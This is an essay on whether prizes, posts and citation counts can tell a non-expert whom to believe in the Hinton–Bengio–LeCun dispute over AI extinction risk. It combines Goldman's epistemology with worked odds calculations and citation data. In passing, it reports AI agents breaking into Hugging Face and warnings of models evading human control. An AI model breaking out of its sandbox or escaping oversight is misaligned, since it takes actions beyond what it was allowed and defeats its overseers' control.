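# Credentials, prizes and citation metrics as proxies for AI risk expertise

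## Three laureates, opposite verdicts, and what a novice can go on

Formal markers of expertise are signs of standing that other people award and anyone can look up, such as a prize, a citation count, a post at a university or company, or a paper accepted by a journal or conference. People who cannot check a technical claim use these markers to decide whom to believe. This causes little trouble with doctors or structural engineers, but it works less well when the people with the best markers contradict each other, as they do over whether artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity.

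Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's nearest equivalent to a Nobel Prize, for their work on deep learning, the neural-network technology used in today's AI systems. Hinton also won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He and Bengio warn of catastrophic risk, meaning the chance that AI causes human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. Forlini (2026) writes in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, an interview for Fortune, that LeCun is the only one of the three who is not deeply concerned. A novice, meaning someone who cannot assess the disputed technical claims and must judge the people who make them, has to choose between laureates.

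### What each of them says

In 2023 Hinton first spoke of a chance of about 10% that AI would have catastrophic consequences, and a year later he raised the figure, according to a Chinese account, 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). The 10% figure returned to the news after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned on 8 September 2026 with a public warning that AI could "kill us all" by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that he personally put the chance above 10% within ten years. Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* then asked Hinton whether he agreed. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026), he answered that "nobody knows how to estimate it" but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and he said yes when she read the figure back to him. He was firmer in rejecting a lower figure,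 saying it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk of only 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

Hinton has used other figures and other time spans. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) gives his estimate as 10% to 20%. He repeated that range for the coming decades in an October interview with the Guardian, as 凤凰网 reports. He added that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to get across that something extremely serious might really happen. He said you would not get into a car if someone told you it had a 10% chance of rolling over. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) quotes him calling such estimates "a wild guess" on CNN. It seems fair to read the 10% as Hinton's way of saying "much too high to ignore", and any calculation that uses it is just as rough.

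Hinton used to place the danger 30 to 50 years away, then 10 to 20, and in September he thought it might be ten years or less, according to 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). In a second Guardian interview, in November, he said he was not a "doomer", but Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'* also quotes him as saying that "it might be that we would have been better off never developing it". He expected a "Chernobyl" this year or next, meaning something like a temporary collapse of a power grid or the financial system. He still had some hope, and NDTV's *Godfather Of AI Warns Of 'Chernobyl-Like' Blackout Event Soon* quotes him telling the Guardian, "My gut is that we're still in control".

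Bengio's public statements of 2026 are warnings without a percentage. In March he told Canada's House of Commons that deploying models "that could evade human control" was unacceptable, and that such models were "on the horizon". IBTimes Australia also quotes him calling the current path "playing Russian roulette with humanity". What troubles him most is agency, meaning systems that act in the world as well as answer questions, and he thinks the time left to respond may be a few years. (The same article still places LeCun at Meta, which he has left, so its smaller details call for some caution.)

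The headline of the Fortune interview of 1 October 2026 applies LeCun's phrase "zero concerns" to human extinction. In Forlini's text, LeCun is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity, but the "zero concerns" are about that summer's incidents with rogue AI agents, mainly the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. LeCun called the incidents "totally preventable" and blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain the agents. He worries more about regulatory capture, in which dominant firms shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out, as De Agostini (2026) reports in *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei*. On 12 October, in Seoul, he dismissed an AI takeover as science fiction, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. His reasons were that present systems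 are not smart enough to control humanity, and that AI will improve gradually across many fields, so no superhuman system can suddenly appear and take over.

The two camps are closer on present systems than the headlines suggest. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, found that systems now in use cannot take control of humanity, and LeCun said much the same in Seoul. They disagree about how fast the next systems will arrive, whether those systems will act on goals of their own, and whether ordinary engineering will keep them under control. Hinton doubts that ordinary engineering will be enough. He told the BBC that someone has to work out how to design a superhuman system "so that it won't want to" get rid of people.

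The dispute is therefore about a probability, which is hard to check against events. If LeCun is right, the next ten years will pass without an extinction. If Hinton's 10% is right, there is still a 90% chance that they will. Several years without an extinction would therefore be roughly what both men expect. An extinction would be strong evidence against LeCun, but no one would be alive to use it. Hinton's Chernobyl is easier to check because it either happens by the end of 2027 or doesn't. Even so, LeCun could blame a blackout on bad engineering, as he did with the Hugging Face attack, and the two would be no closer to agreeing about extinction.

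### Goldman's problem

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether, and on what basis, a layperson can justifiably treat one of two disagreeing experts as more credible than the other. He called this the novice/two-experts problem. He assumes that the novice lacks the time, money or ability to learn enough to judge the subject directly, at least before a decision is due.

A scientist can judge a colleague's claims against her own views of the subject, which the philosopher Philip Kitcher calls calibration. LeCun and Hinton can judge each other this way, but a novice has no views of his own in the field, or none that he would rely on. Goldman compares him to a juror who did not see the crime and hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman asks whether similar checks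 exist for people who claim to understand something rather than to have seen it.

Any such check has to test what a person knows as well as their reputation. Goldman defines an objective expert as someone who has a substantial body of true beliefs about a domain, far more than most people do, and the skill to answer new questions in it correctly. A reputational expert is someone whom many people believe to be an expert, whether or not they are right. Prizes, posts and citation counts are signs of reputation. They reflect what other people think of a researcher, so they help a novice only to the extent that those people were right about the matter at hand.

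Both sides of the current dispute seem to grasp the difference. Hinton says in a new documentary that his reputation makes him a spokesman and that he has a duty to use it fully for this cause, according to the Romanian outlet Știrile ProTV. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton's figure, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific", according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026). Huang is right about reputation in general, and his point also applies to the reassurance from LeCun, who is a scientist too.

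If two people know a field's evidence and their leading colleagues' views of it equally well, but one is largely right about the field's main questions and the other largely wrong, only the first is an expert on Goldman's strong definition. Goldman also allows a weaker sense of the word, which covers anyone with thorough knowledge of the evidence and the competing opinions. Hinton and LeCun could both be experts on AI catastrophe in the weak sense, but they can hardly both be experts in the strong one. A novice cannot learn from certificates which of them falls short, because the people who issue certificates would first have to know the answer.

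### Five kinds of evidence

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might use to decide which of two experts to trust more: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by "meta-experts" (people who judge the experts, including through formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. He does not claim the list is complete.

Novices are weakest at judging the arguments themselves. Much of what an expert says in support of a conclusion is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice cannot tell whether it is true or how strongly it supports the conclusion. One example is whether gradual progress rules out a sudden takeover. A novice can sometimes see, however, that one side keeps answering the other's points while the other leaves objections unanswered. This is some evidence, though inconclusive, that the first side knows the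 subject better. Speed and fluency are weaker evidence, because people can pay for coaching in them. Credentials, prizes and citation metrics don't help with this comparison, so a reader who follows an exchange between LeCun and Hinton closely enough to see which objections each left unanswered can make it without knowing what either has won.

Agreement among other experts is more promising, but extra voices add weight only if they are at least partly independent, so that the second person might have noticed an error that the first one missed. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes; a thousand followers tell the novice no more than the guru did alone. Bengio's agreement with Hinton raises the question of whether their views are independent, which had already come up in 2023, when Hinton and LeCun argued over the phrase "equally qualified experts".

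Formal markers belong mainly with the appraisals by meta-experts. Goldman's examples are academic degrees, professional accreditation and work experience. On his account, established authorities certify a person when they are satisfied that the person has mastered the methods and knows the facts they consider fundamental. A credential therefore reflects agreement between the holder and the certifiers. A novice can infer from it that competent people checked the holder's knowledge, but can infer little about questions on which the certifiers had no settled method or agreed facts at the time. Whether future AI systems will escape human control looks like such a question, since three people with the same top award disagree about it.

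Interests and biases are often the easiest thing for an outsider to find out about. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. In the AI dispute, each side can point to the other's interests. LeCun has founded AMI Labs, a young company that heavy regulation could hurt, to build a type of AI that he expects to displace today's language models. He in turn says that many people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he means effective altruism, a philosophical movement much concerned with the dangers of AI. Hinton has suggested that Nvidia's sales explain some of Huang's confidence. Hinton himself gave up a post at Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that", he told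 MIT Technology Review in *Geoffrey Hinton tells us why he’s now scared of the tech* (2023). Leaving removed one conflict of interest, but after three years as the public face of a warning, he also has a reputation at stake. A novice can therefore learn something from an employer's name, though it may well count against the person who works there.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. In 2000, for example, an ordinary person can't tell whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. If someone's predictions of this kind keep coming true, a novice can infer that the person has expertise without learning any astronomy. Goldman admits that novices seldom have such records. Catastrophic risk adds a second obstacle, because the disputed claim can be checked only if the catastrophe happens.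 The novice would have to rely on how the three men did with other predictions, and then decide how much those resemble this one.

### What a shared prize does to the odds

Goldman works out the force of an expert's opinion with probability theory. He asks how likely the expert would be to hold the opinion if it were true, and how likely if it were false, and divides the first number by the second. The result is a likelihood ratio: how much more probable a piece of evidence is if one claim is true than if its rival is. It fits into a standard rule for changing one's mind:

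> posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are how strongly a person favours one claim over its rival before seeing the evidence, and posterior odds are how strongly they favour it afterwards.

Suppose two engineers disagree about whether a bridge is safe, and exactly one of them is right. A novice starts at even odds. Suppose also that in disputes like this the engineer who is right holds a particular licence half the time, the one who is wrong holds it a quarter of the time, and neither one's licence affects the other's chances. The novice learns that engineer A has the licence and engineer B does not. The chance of this is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375 if A is right and 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 if B is right. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds in favour of A become 3 to 1, and the novice should be 75% confident in A.

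Now suppose both engineers have the licence. The chance of that is 0.5 × 0.25 if A is right and 0.25 × 0.5 if B is right. These are equal, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The same is true of any credential they both hold, however good it is. If 99% of the engineers who are right held the licence and only 1% of those who are wrong, the two products would still be equal, because each multiplies the same two numbers.

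The same thing happens if the novice uses the credential to decide how much weight to give each man's testimony. If he infers from the Turing Award that a laureate is three times as likely to assert a claim about AI risk when it is true as when it is false, Hinton's warning multiplies his odds of serious risk by 3 and LeCun's denial multiplies them by one third, returning them to where they started. Bengio's warning would multiply them by 3 again if he had reached his view independently of Hinton, and by less if he had not.

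A novice whose odds are unchanged by the disagreement can still have reason to take the risk more seriously than LeCun does. Suppose the novice began with even odds on two possibilities, one in which the risk of extinction over ten years is Hinton's 10% and one in which it is practically nil. The average is 5%. A more sceptical novice, at 4 to 1 against Hinton, gets 2%. Most people would want something done about a 2% chance of extinction, and the novice can reach either figure without working out which laureate to believe. The true risk may lie between the two men's estimates or above Hinton's, in which case the calculation should include more than two possibilities.

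Waiting for events helps a novice about as little as counting shared prizes. Ten years without a catastrophe are almost certain if LeCun is right and 90% likely if Hinton is. That likelihood ratio, about 1.1 in LeCun's favour, would raise a novice's confidence in LeCun's view from 50% to 53%. Three years without a catastrophe would raise it to about 51%, if Hinton's risk is spread evenly over the decade.

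A marker is also useless if people who are wrong about a question have it as often as people who are right, because the ratio is then 1 even when only one side of a dispute has it. This matters for Hinton's Nobel, the one major prize the three men do not share. The novice can count it in Hinton's favour only if a physics prize for work on machine learning is more common among people who are right about AI catastrophe than among people who are wrong about it.

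## What a Turing Award or Nobel Prize certifies

Nobody can yet measure how often prizewinners are right about AI catastrophe, because nobody knows who is right. But a novice can find out what the judges considered when they chose the winners. A prize is some evidence about the winner's forecasts if the judges weighed the candidate's judgement about where AI is heading, but if they considered only papers and inventions, it is evidence about that work.

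### How ACM picks a Turing laureate

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which gives the Turing Award, accepts nominations from anyone, according to *Turing Award*, a University of Illinois guide for campus nominators. An older call for nominations in Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, asked for a curriculum vitae listing publications, patents, honors and other awards, a letter from the main nominator explaining which contribution deserved the award, and letters from at least three endorsers. Under more recent rules, which the University of Guelph passes on to its staff, nominators submit letters from prominent people in the candidate's field that give clear evidence of lasting impact. The candidate's main claim to the award must be "a particular outstanding and trend-setting technical achievement".

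A committee then compares the nominees. ACM's president appoints its members, who set their own rules and meet in person for one day a year, according to an older account in Communications of the ACM. ACM publishes the members' names but keeps the nominees and nominators secret. About ten people served in 2018–2019, according to ACM's list of past members, including the computer architect David Patterson, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser and the roboticist Rodney Brooks. They were well placed to judge whether neural networks had changed computing. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, joined only in 2023, and under the rules he too would have been judging technical achievement.

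ACM announced the 2018 award in March 2019. ACM SIGAI's *AI Researchers Win Turing Award* (2019), from the society's AI interest group, reproduces the citation, which honours the three men for "conceptual and engineering breakthroughs" that turned deep neural networks into "a critical component of computing". The press release from ACM (2019) lists what each of them did:

- Hinton showed with two co-authors in 1986 that backpropagation, a method for adjusting the connections in a neural network, lets the network work out its own internal representation of data. In 1983 he had invented the Boltzmann machine, an early learning network, with Terrence Sejnowski. In 2012 he and two students almost halved the error rate in a well-known image-recognition contest.
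- Bengio combined neural networks with probabilistic models of sequences, work that went into a system for reading handwritten cheques. In 2000 he introduced a way of representing the meanings of words as long lists of numbers, and he later helped develop networks that generate original images.
- LeCun developed convolutional networks, now standard in computer vision, and was the first to train one on images of handwritten digits. He also found ways to speed up backpropagation.

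Everything on the list had already worked by 2019. The release's closest reference to the dangers of AI is a line in LeCun's biography saying he co-founded the Partnership on AI, a group that studies AI's consequences for society. ACM did not give him the award for that, and it would be odd to count it in favour of his forecast now.

A better argument for reading foresight into the award is that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun saw the promise of neural networks before most of their colleagues, and a forecaster of AI's dangers also needs to see further than most. Neural networks were "in disrepute" when Hinton began his graduate work in 1972, according to Communications of the ACM's *Neural Net Worth*, and ACM describes the three as part of a small group that still believed in them in the early 2000s. Hinton took the award partly as a vindication, calling it "sort of an acceptance by the computer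 science community that this stuff isn't crazy" in the University of Toronto's *A.M. Turing Award, the 'Nobel Prize of computing,' given to Hinton*. But the argument applies equally to LeCun, who was in the same group.

Prizes can also come decades after the work they recognise. ACM honoured the 1986 backpropagation paper 33 years after it appeared. Marvin Minsky won the Turing Award in 1969, the same year he and Seymour Papert published a book that helped to discredit neural networks. In 1972, someone who knew no computer science and went by prizes would have sided with Minsky over Geoffrey Hinton, then an unknown graduate student in Edinburgh, and would have been wrong about neural networks.

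### The Nobel and the Queen Elizabeth Prize

It is harder to be nominated for the Nobel Prize in Physics than for the Turing Award. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *The nomination and decision process* explains that Academy members and earlier laureates may propose names, but anyone else needs an invitation from the Academy. A former committee member writes in The Conversation that about 3,000 invitations go out each autumn, with replies due by the end of January. A small committee, usually made up of physicists, consults outside experts and writes a report. The Academy's physics members discuss the report, and the whole Academy votes in early October.

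Alfred Nobel's will reserves the physics prize for the most important discovery or invention in the field. Hinton and John Hopfield shared the 2024 prize for "foundational discoveries and inventions" that made it possible for artificial neural networks to learn, according to the citation quoted in WBUR's *The ‘Godfather of AI’ says we can’t afford to get it wrong* (2025). Hinton's link to physics was mainly the Boltzmann machine, which borrows its mathematics from the physics of large numbers of particles. The Academy was judging work about forty years old, and ACM had already listed the Boltzmann machine in 2019 among the contributions that won Hinton the Turing Award.

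The 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering brought the three men together again. QEPrize, the organisation that runs it, names seven laureates:

| Laureates | Work the prize honours |
| --- | --- |
| Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, John Hopfield, Yann LeCun | Conceptual foundations of neural networks |
| Jensen Huang, Bill Dally | The chips on which machine learning runs |
| Fei-Fei Li | ImageNet, a labelled image collection for training and testing |

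They shared £500,000, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering.

Of these prizes, the Queen Elizabeth Prize comes closest to judging AI's effect on people, because it goes to engineers whose innovations "have been of global benefit to humanity". That phrase lends little support to LeCun's optimism, since the judges were looking at benefits AI had already brought, and Hinton and Bengio don't deny that there have been some. The laureates' statements in QEPrize's *His Majesty The King presents 2024 and 2025 Queen Elizabeth Prizes* show that sharing the award didn't commit them to a common view of the future. Bengio said the technology "presents major risks" and that humanity was at a crossroads. Hinton hoped the award would encourage work on "the challenge of making AI safe". LeCun looked forward to AI assistants that would amplify human intelligence, and said that much research remained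 to be done before machines could match animals and humans.

Six of the seven also appeared on a panel. According to The Decoder, LeCun told the panel "We're missing something big still" and said that large language models would not reach human intelligence. Bengio did not think anyone could predict where the technology would be in two, five or ten years. Huang, who was also on the panel, has since attacked Hinton's 10% figure as unscientific. They too hold the same prize, although Huang won his for chips.

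### Does Hinton's extra Nobel break the tie?

The best reason to give the Nobel some weight is that the Academy's physicists and outside experts, who were mostly different people from ACM's committee, also judged Hinton's work outstanding. If general scientific ability helps at all in thinking about AI risk, and the Nobel is a sign of that ability, a novice should lean slightly towards Hinton. Hinton had been warning publicly about AI for well over a year when the Academy chose him, so its members evidently either did not regard him as a crank or did not care whether he was one.

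The reasons against seem stronger to me than that, but they need setting out, since a Nobel carries so much weight with the public. 

There is no Nobel Prize for computer science. Hinton could win the physics prize because part of his work drew on physics, which is less obviously true of LeCun's convolutional networks. Bengio, Hinton's main ally, has no Nobel either, so anyone who counts the lack of one against LeCun must also count it against Bengio.

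The Academy also keeps its nomination papers closed for fifty years, so outsiders will not know until the 2070s whether anyone nominated LeCun or, if so, what the committee thought of him. The Academy can award the prize to up to three people a year and chose two in 2024, so the limit does not explain his omission.

When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics on 8 October 2024, he gained a second major prize but no new knowledge of AI. The public learned that a group of physicists thought very highly of work from the 1980s, and LeCun has never disputed the quality of that work.

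Even giving the Nobel generous weight changes little. Suppose, as a guess, that when two Turing laureates disagree and only one has a Nobel, that one is right 55% of the time. A novice who was evenly split between Hinton and LeCun would then be 55% confident in Hinton. If the novice averages Hinton's 10% with LeCun's near-zero as before, but with these new weights, their estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 5.5%. Nobody would change a policy over half a point.

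### Thresholds and rankings

People use prizes as a threshold or as a ranking. As a threshold, a prize shows that competent people hold a view, so nobody can fairly dismiss it as ignorant. As a ranking, it is supposed to show which of two competent people is right.

The Nobel announcement prompted an argument about this the same day on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI. *Why do you care that Geoffrey Hinton worries about AI x-risk?* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk) started the discussion. The poster had changed their mind very little because of either Hinton or LeCun, and suspected that people cited Hinton only because it worked on the public and on elites. Several replies agreed that outreach was the main reason. One commenter said Hinton's concerns are evidence that worrying "isn't silly" more than that it "is correct". The commenter argued that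 Hinton plainly has deep technical knowledge and has no obvious stake in frightening people, apart perhaps from some Google shares. Another thought his views refuted the claim that no serious people in the field were worried, but had no bearing on the arguments themselves.

One commenter in the thread suggested that Hinton might have seen unreleased models at Google. That would be a reason to rank him above an outsider, but it would come from his job rather than his awards, and LeCun was similarly placed at Meta.

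The threshold use can matter much more than the tie-break. Someone who assumes that only cranks worry about extinction might give Hinton's view a 1% chance of being right. On the same figures as before, their estimate of the risk is 0.1%. If they then learn that one of the people who made modern AI possible holds the view, they might raise its chance of being right to 20%, which makes their estimate of the risk 2%, twenty times what it was. Hearing that LeCun disagrees should lower that estimate somewhat, but they can't go back to believing that only cranks are worried. These numbers are invented, and how far someone should move depends on how dismissive they were at first.

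Once one prize has shown that someone understands a field, a second adds little. The Turing Award had already shown that Hinton understands neural networks, so his Nobel Prize mattered mostly to people who had never heard of the Turing Award. LeCun has also won the Turing Award, so a novice has no more grounds to dismiss his reassurance as ignorant than to dismiss Hinton's warning.

The threshold covers less than it may appear to. One LessWrong commenter recalled Hinton's argument that digital minds have an advantage over brains because many copies of a network can learn from different data and then pool what they learned. His prizes are good evidence that he understands this. Another commenter summed up his case as the worry that something much smarter than us, which we don't know how to control, might go badly for us. His work on backpropagation gives him no special authority on that question,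 and prizewinners sometimes back mistaken ideas outside their own field.

Broadcasters tend to blur the two uses. Meghna Chakrabarti, who interviewed Hinton for WBUR in January 2025, wanted to go through his work first so that listeners could "take your potential predictions here with much greater seriousness". That was sensible if listeners were inclined to dismiss his predictions, but they would be wrong to conclude from it that he was more likely to be right than LeCun, whose record is comparable.

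Hinton's remark that his reputation makes him a spokesman fits the threshold use, because a spokesman needs a hearing and Hinton gets one. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October 2026 he joined 400 scientists in calling for a global body to contain AI. His name makes it more likely that ministers will read such a letter, whether or not its arguments are good.

### The Matthew effect

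In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton named the way recognition brings further recognition the Matthew effect, after the line in the Gospel of Matthew about more being given to those who already have. Famous scientists get more credit than unknown colleagues for similar work, and they tend to get most of the credit for joint papers. That credit brings them better posts and more prizes, which add to their fame.

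The prize rules leave room for the Matthew effect, the tendency of already recognized scientists to receive more recognition. ACM's older call asked nominators to list the candidate's earlier awards, so the committee saw them alongside the work. Former Nobel laureates can always nominate for the physics prize. Sejnowski, who invented the Boltzmann machine with Hinton, did not share the 2024 Nobel, although the prize had room for a third laureate. The Matthew effect is only one possible explanation, and the Academy may have had good reasons.

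The effect is hard to measure because prizewinners usually do better work than other people and would have collected more recognition anyway. Pierre Azoulay, Toby Stuart and Yanbo Wang addressed this problem in a 2014 paper, *Matthew: Effect or Fable?* They studied biomedical scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American funder, had appointed as investigators, which is a considerable honour. They compared citations to papers these scientists had published before the appointment with citations to closely matched papers by scientists without it. The appointment could not have improved papers already in print, so any extra citations had to come from the scientists' new standing.

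The extra citations were few and soon faded. The boost was larger for papers whose quality was hard to judge, and for scientists who had been relatively obscure. On this evidence, a Nobel probably did little for Hinton's standing among AI researchers, who knew his work well. The effect on the public may be larger, since most people cannot judge the work. The study did not test that, however. It looked at biomedical researchers citing each other's papers, which is quite different from voters listening to an interview.

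Even a small Matthew effect matters to a novice who adds up formal markers. Suppose he compares Hinton with a sceptic who has none, and thinks that a major prize, a very high citation count and a university chair would each double the odds that their holder is right. Starting from even odds, he would reach 8 to 1 if the three were independent. If the chair and the citations came because of the prize, they would add no evidence and the odds would stay at 2 to 1. For most scientists the correct odds lie somewhere in between, and a novice has no easy way of finding out where.

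Citations, chairs and prizes would overlap even without a Matthew effect, because the same good work earns all three. In that case, each new one is further evidence that the work was good. Hinton's and LeCun's work was very good, but a fourth or fifth honour for either of them would still be a judgement on that work, not on his expertise in AI risk.

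## What citation counts measure

Citation counts look like the most objective formal marker of expertise, because no committee votes on them and anyone can compare them. Some surveys of AI experts use them to decide whom to ask. On Google Scholar, Bengio and Hinton each have more than a million citations, and LeCun probably has a little over half a million. A novice could easily conclude that the side worried about AI risk has twice the expertise.

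### How a count arises

A citation is an entry in one document's reference list that points to another document. Google Scholar's software searches the web for scholarly documents, reads their reference lists and matches each entry to a work in its index. The figure under a paper's title is the number of documents that cite it. Researchers who set up a profile confirm which papers are theirs, and the software adds up the citations to those papers.

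A paper's citation count rises by one whether the citing researcher built on the paper or thinks it is wrong. Every co-author also gets the whole citation, so a thesis that cites a paper with eight authors adds one to each author's total.

A single famous paper can dominate a total, so the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index in 2005 to reward people whose papers do well repeatedly. It is the largest number h such that a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. To find it, sort the papers from most to least cited and go down the list for as long as each paper has at least as many citations as its rank. In symbols, if c_k is the number of citations to the paper in place k, then

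> h = the largest k for which c_k ≥ k

Take a researcher with seven papers:

| Rank | Citations | Citations at least equal to rank? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50 | Yes |
| 2 | 18 | Yes |
| 3 | 9 | Yes |
| 4 | 5 | Yes |
| 5 | 4 | No |
| 6 | 4 | No |
| 7 | 1 | No |

If a researcher's four most cited papers have at least five citations each and her fifth has four, her h-index is 4. One more citation to the fifth paper would raise it to 5, while ten thousand more to the top paper would leave it at 4. The index therefore ignores most of a very famous researcher's citations. Yann LeCun's h-index in one database is 118, which requires only 13,924 citations (118 × 118), but the same database lists about 250,000 for him.

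### Why the totals differ

Bengio reached a million citations before Hinton, who did so in January 2026. Mila, the Montreal institute Bengio founded, announced his milestone on 27 October 2025 in *AI Researcher Yoshua Bengio Becomes First Living Scientist to Reach 1 Million*.

Other databases give lower totals than Google Scholar. Web of Science and Scopus, the subscription services that many universities use, count citations only from the journals, conference proceedings and books they have chosen to cover. Google Scholar also counts citations in preprints, papers posted online without waiting for peer review, anywhere on the internet, according to Scientific American's *‘Godfather of AI’ Breaks Major Science Research Record*, a reprint of a Nature news story. The difference matters a lot in machine learning, where researchers post many preprints. OpenAlex, a free database, falls somewhere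 in between. Profalytics' *Yann LeCun*, which draws on OpenAlex, puts Google Scholar's totals at typically 1.5 to 3 times higher than OpenAlex's, because Google Scholar also covers theses, books and informally published material that OpenAlex leaves out.

The profiles *Yann LeCun*, *Geoffrey E. Hinton* and *Yoshua Bengio* from AnswerThis, a company that sells research software, give figures that appear to come from OpenAlex. Profalytics' *Geoffrey E. Hinton* gives the same number after rounding. None of the profiles has a date, but AnswerThis' figures for LeCun probably come from late May 2026 or later, since Profalytics' nearly identical profile of him includes a paper that came out on 20 May.

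| | Hinton | Bengio | LeCun |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google Scholar citations | 1 million in January 2026 | 1 million in October 2025 | About 500,000 to 570,000 (estimate) |
| OpenAlex citations | 447,968 | 440,982 | 249,943 |
| Works in OpenAlex | 384 | 1,276 | 480 |
| Citations per work | 1,167 | 346 | 521 |
| OpenAlex h-index | 137 | 183 | 118 |

The estimate for LeCun assumes that his Google Scholar total is about 2 to 2.3 times his OpenAlex total, as it is for the other two men. His true figure could be some way outside that range.

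LeCun ranks below Hinton and Bengio on both citation totals and on the h-index, but above Bengio on citations per work. Hinton has more citations than Bengio on OpenAlex but a lower h-index, so someone could use a respectable measure to rank either of them above the other.

Errors in matching papers to people also change citation totals. AnswerThis has published three versions of Bengio's profile, which can be ordered by the rising citation count of his most-cited paper. The first gave him 502,483 citations and an h-index of 213, the second 479,505 and 187, and the newest 440,982 and 183. His total fell even though his most-cited paper gained about 10,000 citations over the same period. OpenAlex most likely stopped attributing some works to him, since the number of works on his profile fell from 1,509 to 1,276.

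The affiliations are also unreliable. One version places Bengio at a "Centre Universitaire de Mila" in Algeria, apparently because the town of Mila shares its name with his institute, and another places him in Wellington, New Zealand. Profalytics lists LeCun at the Facility for Antiproton and Ion Research, a particle-physics centre that shares the initials FAIR with Meta's AI laboratory.

Rankless, a site that uses the OpenAlex database, warns on its *Yann LeCun* page that the database has incomplete records and does not always tell authors apart. In *The myth of the academic superstar*, Anne-Wil Harzing found that merging different authors under one name seriously distorts a well-known list of the top 1% of cited academics.

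None of these errors explains LeCun's lower total. Rankless counts a citation only if the citing paper has itself been cited. Under this stricter rule, LeCun has 94,100 citations, while Rankless' *Yoshua Bengio* lists 160,900 for Bengio, 1.7 times as many. On the AnswerThis figures, Bengio has between 1.8 and 2 times as many citations as LeCun, depending on the version.

### What the totals are made of

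*Deep learning*, a 2015 Nature review by Hinton, Bengio and LeCun, is the most-cited paper for each of them, with about 80,000 citations in OpenAlex. Each citation adds one to all three men's totals. The review makes up 18% of Hinton's and Bengio's OpenAlex citations and 32% of LeCun's. LeCun's second most-cited paper, a 1998 study of document recognition with 58,013 citations, also has Bengio as a co-author. Together the two papers supply 56% of LeCun's total, so most of the citations behind LeCun's reassurance about AI risk also count toward the total of Bengio, who warns about it.

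Without the review, Hinton and Bengio each have about 2.2 times as many citations as LeCun, up from about 1.8 times with it. The review added the same number of citations to each total, which made the ratios between them smaller.

Hinton's lead over LeCun comes mostly from four papers:

- *ImageNet classification with deep convolutional neural networks*, the 2012 paper that described the winning entry in the image-recognition contest, has 75,677 citations.
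- A 2008 paper on t-SNE, a way of drawing complicated data as a two-dimensional map, has 35,713.
- A 2014 paper on dropout, which makes a network more reliable by switching off random parts of it during training, has 34,247.
- The 1986 backpropagation paper has 30,617.

They add up to 176,254 citations, and Hinton leads LeCun by 198,025. None of the four is about whether AI might escape human control.

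"Generative Adversarial Nets," a 2014 paper Bengio wrote with seven others, describes a system in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to spot them. Scientific American reports that it has more than 105,000 citations on Google Scholar, about a tenth of Bengio's million. OpenAlex lists between 12,696 and 23,354 for the same paper, depending on the version of his profile, possibly because it files the conference paper and a 2020 reprint separately.

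No database tracks how much of each researcher's citation total comes from work on AI risk, but the share must be very small. No paper on the subject appears among the most-cited works that AnswerThis lists for Bengio, Hinton or LeCun. Bengio has written the most about it, including *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a 2024 article in Science with Hinton and about two dozen others. If his risk papers had brought him 10,000 Google Scholar citations, a generous guess, they would account for 1% of his total. Hinton has published less on the subject, so his share is probably well below that. LeCun has argued against extinction risk mainly in interviews and on social media, which add almost nothing to a citation count, so his share is close to zero. Profalytics lists technical topics for his papers, such as image retrieval and neural networks.

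The growth of machine learning has raised all three totals. Kaiming He, whose paper is the most cited of the century, told Nature that Bengio's million citations showed how popular the field had become. A Nature analysis that ranked papers across five databases found that eight of the ten most-cited papers of the century are on machine learning. The University of Toronto's *Four papers authored by U of T scholars* reports that Hinton's 2012 ImageNet paper came eighth.

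Citation counts depend so much on the size of a field that comparing them across subjects is nearly meaningless. Semafor's *AI ‘Godfather’ hits record 1 million citations on Google Scholar* (2025) compares the 105,000 citations to the adversarial-nets paper, which Bengio co-wrote, with 11,000 for Einstein's 1915 paper on general relativity. Few people would call the first paper nine times as important. Far more people work in machine learning today than ever worked on general relativity, and physicists who use relativity seldom cite Einstein's original paper because the theory's origin is well known.

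### Whether citations track quality

Google Scholar describes its citation-based journal rankings as a quick way for authors to gauge "the visibility and influence" of recent articles. It doesn't claim that citation counts measure whether those articles are correct, and influential work can be mistaken.

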